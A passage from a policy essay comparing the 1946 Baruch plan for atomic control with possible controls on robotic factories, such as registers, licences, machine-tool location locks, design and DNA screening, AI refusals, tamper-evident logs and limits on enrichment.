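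The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected them. The Soviet Union also wanted nuclear weapons banned before controls began, while the United States would not give up its bombs until controls were in place. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

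Softer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate in 1946, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) notes that by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more abundant than people had thought, so the plan to own every mine was no longer workable. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, inspects nuclear material but does not own the industry.

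### How much of that reasoning applies to factories?

Relying on inspection alone would be even less practical for general-purpose factories. The Oak Ridge plants could only enrich uranium, so an inspector at least knew what to measure. A robotic factory might make pump housings one day and centrifuge parts the next, so an inspector might see only the pump housings.

International ownership is much less suitable. The consultants thought the problem manageable because everything depended on uranium, and they warned that it would be far harder if atomic energy could come from "clay or iron or some other common material". Robots and machine tools are made largely of such a material, iron. The Authority would also have taken over an industry that hardly existed outside the American weapons programme, whereas an agency that owned every capable robotic factory would control much of the world's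 manufacturing, a frightening concentration of power in itself.

The "red light" can work without international ownership. If the law required owners to register every factory above a certain capability, an unregistered factory would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what it was making. The regulator would also still need the technical competence that the consultants insisted on. If it understood automated production less well than the owners did, it would miss new dangers, and it would probably need capable AI of its own to keep up.

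In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it still could not agree with the Soviet Union on how to control them. Robotic factories already have many owners, and the possible controls on them need the consent of different groups.

| Measure | How it would work | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Register of large or self-expanding factories | Owners report their machines, output and growth | Host governments, and a treaty if foreigners are to check |
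| Licences for operators | A regulator approves who may run a capable factory | Host governments |
| Customer checks | Sellers of machines or parts verify the buyer and the stated use | Machine makers, distributors and factory owners |
| Screening of production files | Software compares each job with controlled designs | Makers of machine controllers, and a trusted keeper of the list |
| Refusals by the controlling AI | The AI declines work that seems to serve a weapons programme | AI developers, and owners who accept a model they can't alter |
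| Tamper-evident logs | Machines keep records that reveal later changes | Owners, machine makers and an inspectorate |
| Limits on self-replication | New machines need outside parts or codes to run | Makers of chips and controllers, and governments that want fast growth |

### Registers and licences

A register needs a threshold for inclusion. One based on size would cover the huge sites that satellites can see anyway but miss a modest workshop, which may be all that a centrifuge programme needs for its parts. Thousands of ordinary engineering firms would have to register if the threshold were capability. For 3D printing, Grand-Clément and Reinertsen suggest a compromise in which risk profiles based on the type of machine, output and user would place the strictest duties on the few combinations that could do the most harm.

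Controls on factories that build more factories must also account for growth. Suppose owners must register once they have 1,000 robots. An owner who starts with 60 robots and doubles that number every year would reach the threshold in about four years, or in about two if the number doubled every six months. A register that owners updated every five years would miss both. Requiring owners to report expansion as it happens would solve this only for owners who report honestly.

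Experience with voluntary reporting is discouraging. States are supposed to report their trade in conventional arms to a UN register, and they can also list weapons they acquire from their own industries. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen find that few states report the weapons they make at home. Governments would probably be at least as reluctant to describe their most advanced factories to rivals.

Licensing goes further than a register, because a regulator can refuse permission or take it away. But a licence does little to prevent proliferation unless the regulator has instructions to consider it. Acton describes how American regulators spent three years deciding whether to license the SILEX laser enrichment plant in North Carolina. They held that their role in non-proliferation was limited to the company's handling of classified information, and left the rest to the executive branch, which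 ignored it. The only proliferation assessment by anyone with detailed knowledge of the process came from the company that wanted the licence. It was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. If an enrichment technology got so little scrutiny, an office that licenses furniture and car-part factories is unlikely to do better without explicit instructions.

State-owned factories are harder to control, because a government that wants a bomb would be licensing itself. National licences could therefore restrain companies and their customers, but not the small states that stand to gain most from robotic industry. An outside body would need the right to inspect those states' factories, and governments have mostly allowed such inspections only at nuclear sites.

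A licensor would also gain great power. An official who could close any capable factory could use that threat to harm political opponents or help a friendly company. Narrow legal grounds for refusal, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce this risk, as they do in other licensed industries. They would help less if the licensor were a foreign government or a dominant robot maker, because a factory owner might have no court in which to challenge its decisions.

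### Machines that lock when moved

A country that makes robots can attach conditions to their sale. Acton calls this strategy "develop and disseminate", and the United States has used it for ordinary power reactors since the 1950s. Makers of precision machine tools already attach similar conditions to their sales, and their experience is the closest working precedent for controlling general-purpose factories.

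Toolmakers worried about resale, because a machine sold to an approved customer could later be moved to a country under embargo. According to American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs*, the Japanese maker Citizen began fitting motion detectors to machines bound for Asian countries in 2001 and made them standard on all its new machines in April 2007, although the law did not require this. Mazak, another Japanese maker, followed. According to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*, moving a Mazak machine trips its detector, and the machine will not restart until the owner gets a new code from the company.

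DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes a stricter version. The company puts a satellite positioning device in every machine. Before a machine can run, an authorised employee registers its intended location, and a colleague visits the site to confirm that this matches the position given by the device. If somebody moves the machine without permission, it will not run. Before a sale, the company also checks the customer's business through documents and visits, and sends doubtful cases to a committee of its whole board.

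These locks show that a manufacturer can keep some control over expensive industrial equipment for years after selling it, and that enough customers will accept this for the company to stay in business. The drawback for customers is mostly inconvenience. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) tells owners to consult the supplier if they merge with another firm, go bankrupt, scrap the machine, or have to move it because of a natural disaster. Mazak's American president admitted that some customers might be reluctant to buy machines with the detectors.

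It is hard to know how many diversions the locks have prevented, partly because a buyer who gives up in advance leaves no trace, but evidence from Russia shows their limits. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants, and that about 80 per cent had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of 2022. A machine that reached its approved site legally and stayed there would never trigger a relocation lock, though danger may still come from a change in what the factory makes or in government policy.

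Older machines also need repairs, which gives suppliers a second chance to withhold help. Yurchenko (2026), in *Investigation*, reports from leaked documents that more than 50 Russian defence companies were using precision machinery from Germany, Switzerland and Sweden, and that a Swiss-linked service firm in Russia kept it running and helped to find Western spare parts. The campaign group B4Ukraine, in *Block Western CNCs, then Russia’s arsenal fails*, wants makers to stop servicing and updating machines in Russia and to fit trackers to new ones. The leaked documents support the group's view that the factories depend on such help, but they also show that an intermediary can provide it when the original makers don't.

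Intermediaries weaken customer checks too. B4Ukraine complains that toolmakers check only sanctions lists and deal freely with distributors. The Kyiv Independent's *Japan finds Russian military got banned machine tools through Chinese companies* reports that, in August 2025, a Ukrainian official said Japan's economy ministry had uncovered a supply route through intermediaries. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can’t Solve* later traced sanctioned Chinese suppliers through four years of Moscow trade fairs and found them still bringing Western technology to Russia's arms industry. These sources are campaigning or Ukrainian and have an interest in stricter controls, but a case from a different country also suggests that intermediaries weaken checks.

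Online Journalism Awards' *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China’s nuclear program* describes an investigation by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which analysed more than 900 bidding and contract documents that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had disclosed since 2022. Nikkei found that the laboratory had bought many Western machine tools despite export restrictions. Because the documents were public, a determined customer check could have found at least some of this evidence. AI could read millions of such records, so customer checks are one of the few controls that should get cheaper and better as AI improves.

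If the world's stock of factory equipment doubled every year and every new machine had a lock, older machines without one would make up only about 3 per cent of the total after five years (1/32). But this growth would not reduce their number, and a small weapons programme would need very few. Locks on all new machines would therefore do more to prevent a large, fast-growing secret industry than to prevent a single workshop.

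Locks also give the manufacturer power over its customers. In *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products*, Moody objects that owners can no longer decide where to put their own equipment, and that makers have used the technology to help repossess machines from customers behind on lease payments. The stakes would be higher with robots, because a company or government that could switch off most of another country's factories would have a weapon against that country. Importing countries would therefore have a good reason to develop robots without locks.

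### Screening what a factory makes

A location lock does not restrict what the owner makes. Screening would check each job before the machines start. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen suggest exploring software that detects illicit use of design files, perhaps with AI, and digital watermarks that identify controlled files wherever they appear.

Colour photocopiers have done a simple version of this for decades. Many will not copy banknotes, because central banks print a pattern on the notes that the machines can detect. The method works well because the central banks that make the originals cooperate. An established centrifuge company could similarly protect its drawings with a watermark, but a new design worked out by an engineer or an AI would carry no mark.

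If a design has no mark, the software has to judge its shape. In early 2026 lawmakers in several American states, including California, New York and Washington, considered requiring manufacturers to build such a check into 3D printers to stop them from making firearm parts. Hobbyists and digital-rights groups objected that the software would block harmless objects, might send private designs to outsiders, and could not be applied to printers that people already own or build themselves. These proposals are evidence of political demand for screening, but provide little evidence of how accurate it would be.

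Guns are also easier to screen for than centrifuges. A complete pistol frame has a recognisable shape and few other uses, although a spring or short tube from the same gun could belong to many products. Most parts of an enrichment plant, such as pipes, valves, frames, pumps and motor housings, also look like parts for ordinary uses. A list detailed enough to identify the specialised parts would itself be sensitive because it would reveal what they look like, so somebody would have to keep it secret while letting millions of machines consult it.

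Even good software would raise many false alarms. Suppose a country's automated factories take 10 million orders a year, and 20 of them are for a secret centrifuge programme. A screen that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag 19 of the 20 and about 100,000 innocent orders. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 50,000 hours a year, or roughly 30 full-time staff. A country could easily afford that, but only about one alarm in 5,000 would be real, and the reviewer would often be looking at a plain metal part from a customer with a believable explanation. These numbers are invented, but a screen for rare orders would have the same problem at any realistic error rate.

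Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with a similar task since the 2000s. When a customer sends a genetic sequence, software compares it with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and staff investigate any match and check who the customer is. A consortium of such companies, founded in 2009, says its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. Non-profit groups offer free screening software, so a large part of the cost is paying experts to investigate matches.

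Screening of synthetic DNA orders is still mostly voluntary. A 2024 US framework would have required it of companies supplying federally funded research, but in May 2025 the White House ordered a replacement within 90 days and then missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025. Until screening rules are binding, firms that screen carefully will have higher costs than competitors that don't.

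Tests have also found serious gaps in screening. In an exercise made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 suppliers. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that some AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins had got past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. This second result is more encouraging because it shows that screeners can improve their tools quickly once somebody tests them. Factory screening would need similar authorised testing.

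DNA is easier to screen than machine parts because its sequence largely determines what it does. A toxin gene codes for the same toxin in any laboratory, whereas the drawing of a metal tube doesn't determine whether the tube will hold uranium gas or hydraulic oil. But desktop machines let laboratories make DNA without ordering it from a supplier, much as robotic factories would let their owners make parts.

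### Could the controlling AI refuse?

An AI that ran a whole factory might be much better at judging what a product is for than software that checks one file at a time, because it would see all the parts together, along with the materials, the test results and the customer's questions. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen point out that when many subcontractors share the work, nobody has a full view of who is making what. An AI that designed the product, ordered the materials and coordinated the suppliers would have that view.

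Refusal would also matter most to the customers who gain most from AI. A state like Gaddafi's Libya would need an AI to diagnose failures and commission the plant, and it could hardly hide the plant's purpose through many months of asking for that help. A competent state with its own engineers could break the work into innocent-looking jobs, but such a state could have built a basic centrifuge without AI.

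The refusals would have to allow lawful work. Urenco and Centrus build centrifuges under licence and would want the same AI to help them. A developer could give verified companies a model that assists with enrichment and block the general version from doing so. This would be another licensing system, and unless governments set the rules, a few AI companies would make decisions about nuclear technology.

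Whether AI models would refuse to help make nuclear weapons depends on who controls them. A factory owner who rents AI from a developer that enforces its rules can't easily change those rules, but an owner who has the model itself may be able to. A government that trains its own models can choose to have them help. Refusals could therefore restrain companies, armed groups and states that rely on foreign AI, but do little to restrain a state with a strong AI industry. For now, most such states already have nuclear weapons or could build them without robots.

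### Logs and trade secrets

Owners would object to nearly all these measures because their production files are valuable. The consultants of 1946 expected Americans to find inspectors' "prying" into industrial secrets as obnoxious as anyone else would, even though they were considering only a few nuclear plants rather than every advanced manufacturer.

Tamper-evident logs would reduce this conflict. The factory's machines record each job, and each entry includes a short mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one in the next entry. The owner sends only the latest fingerprint to an inspectorate, perhaps once a day. The inspectorate learns nothing about the products, but the owner can no longer change earlier entries without being detected. If a court or a treaty body later has grounds for suspicion,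 it can require the owner to disclose the relevant entries, then check them against the fingerprints.

Grand-Clément and Reinertsen recommend similar audit trails for companies that print military parts, along with certified production sites that control access to design files. The technique is cheap and well understood, but it proves only that a record hasn't changed. An entry could have been false or missing from the start. To judge whether the log was complete, inspectors would need independent evidence, such as how much electricity and metal the factory used.

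### Limits on copying

If the main fear is that one imported factory could become thirty, governments could try to limit the copying of factories instead of what they make. Machine makers already have a legal basis for this. In one of the standard letters that the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association reproduces, the buyer promises to use "the goods and their replicas" only for civil purposes, and never to resell either without written consent. A promise is weak protection against a government that intends to break it, but a supplier could reinforce it by selling controllers that work only in registered machines.

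The limit would hold as long as the owner could not make the controllers. A factory with 1,000 robots and 500 spare controllers could grow to 1,500 robots and no further. Advanced chips could play the role that uranium had in the 1946 plan, as the one scarce input on which everything else depends, and their production is concentrated in even fewer hands than uranium mining was. But chips are scarce because few companies have learned to make them, rather than because of geology as with uranium. A large enough robotic industry might eventually learn, and it would have a stronger incentive if foreigners were rationing its growth.

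Governments would also give up much of what makes robotic industry attractive. A country that agreed to slow its factories' expansion would fear falling behind one that had not. The consultants thought this same rivalry would defeat inspection. The United States and China would each have to accept the limit and verify that the other was keeping to it.

A perfect limit would keep down the number of owners of capable factories and give governments more time to identify them. It would still not stop an owner from using a single factory to make centrifuges.

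### Controls that stay nuclear

Nuclear material is much easier to recognise than an automated factory that needs controlling. A uranium atom cannot become another element except in a reactor or by slow natural decay, so the uranium-235 entering an enrichment plant must equal the amount that leaves in the product and waste plus the amount that remains inside. Acton explains that inspectors use this balance to compare what a plant should hold with what it does hold. Their conclusions are statistical, because measurements are never exact and inspectors can only sample, but they look for small quantities. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb.

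Nothing similar is possible for general manufacturing. A factory that used 10,000 tonnes of steel a year and measured it to within 1 per cent could lose track of 100 tonnes without raising suspicion. Even if inspectors found that steel was missing, they would learn almost nothing, because steel has so many uses.

Nuclear controls also have far fewer places to cover than controls on automated factories would. By Acton's count about a decade ago, some 110 states could make at least some of the dual-use components that nuclear facilities need, 71 states and Taiwan had significant amounts of nuclear material, and 14 states ran enrichment plants. Robots would extend the ability to make such components towards every country in the world, but they need not spread enrichment plants if governments can keep those rare.

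Recent American policy has moved in the other direction. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, find it contradictory that the United States is ready to use force against enrichment in Iran but tolerates the same technology elsewhere. In late 2025 the White House announced support for a process leading to enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, which earlier administrations had opposed. A pending nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia may not rule out enrichment there. A May 2025 executive order calls for at least 19 more nuclear cooperation agreements by the end of 2028, in addition to the 26 in force, and Mintz and Sharp worry that negotiators in a hurry will make concessions on enrichment.

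Their framework is meant to meet the growing demand for nuclear energy without giving more countries access to enrichment. A forum post by Marlin (2026) quotes the article's recommendation that Washington combine nuclear exports with "creative fuel-sharing alternatives" and tougher safeguards. One kind of fuel-sharing has existed since 2019, when the IAEA began keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that a country can buy if its normal supply fails for political reasons. A state with a dependable supply of fuel has a weaker civilian reason to build its own enrichment plant.

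Limiting enrichment would preserve the "red light" of 1946 with a fraction of the effort needed to control factories. If a country has no lawful enrichment, the discovery of any centrifuge plant is a clear warning. If it already has a lawful plant, inspectors must establish whether a second one is secret or merely unfinished, and which plant the engineers and suppliers they have noticed work for. Cheap robotic construction makes a clear warning more valuable, because governments would have less time to argue about what a new plant was for.

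An agreement among a few governments and enrichment companies would do much to limit the spread of enrichment technology, since few others have it to share. But they have commercial reasons to break such an agreement, and many states resent a rule that lets some countries enrich uranium but not others. South Korea, for example, can reasonably ask why Japan is allowed to enrich when it is not. The NPT does not forbid enrichment, so suppliers have to offer countries something in return for forgoing it, such as cheap fuel, a share in a foreign plant or help with waste.

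Nuclear controls also have gaps. A state with its own uranium deposits can mine them secretly, and Iran has shown that a government can shut inspectors out when they are most needed. Evidence from factories would help in those cases. The Additional Protocol already requires states to declare where they make centrifuge rotors, so inspectors could ask for production logs from a few dozen relevant factories. This would be much less demanding than licensing all of industry, though a determined government could still refuse.

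The remaining approach is to give governments less reason to want the bomb. It is slow and uncertain, but it doesn't depend on who owns which machines. A security guarantee that South Korea trusts would work equally well whether a centrifuge plant took three years to build or one. Reassurance has to go in both directions, since a country that acquires enrichment for civilian reasons can alarm its neighbours. An October 2026 policy brief by Sharp, Celia McDowall and Toby Dalton, listed on the MIT Center for International Studies page *Matthew Sharp*, discusses why South Korea should reassure others that it does not intend to acquire nuclear weapons.
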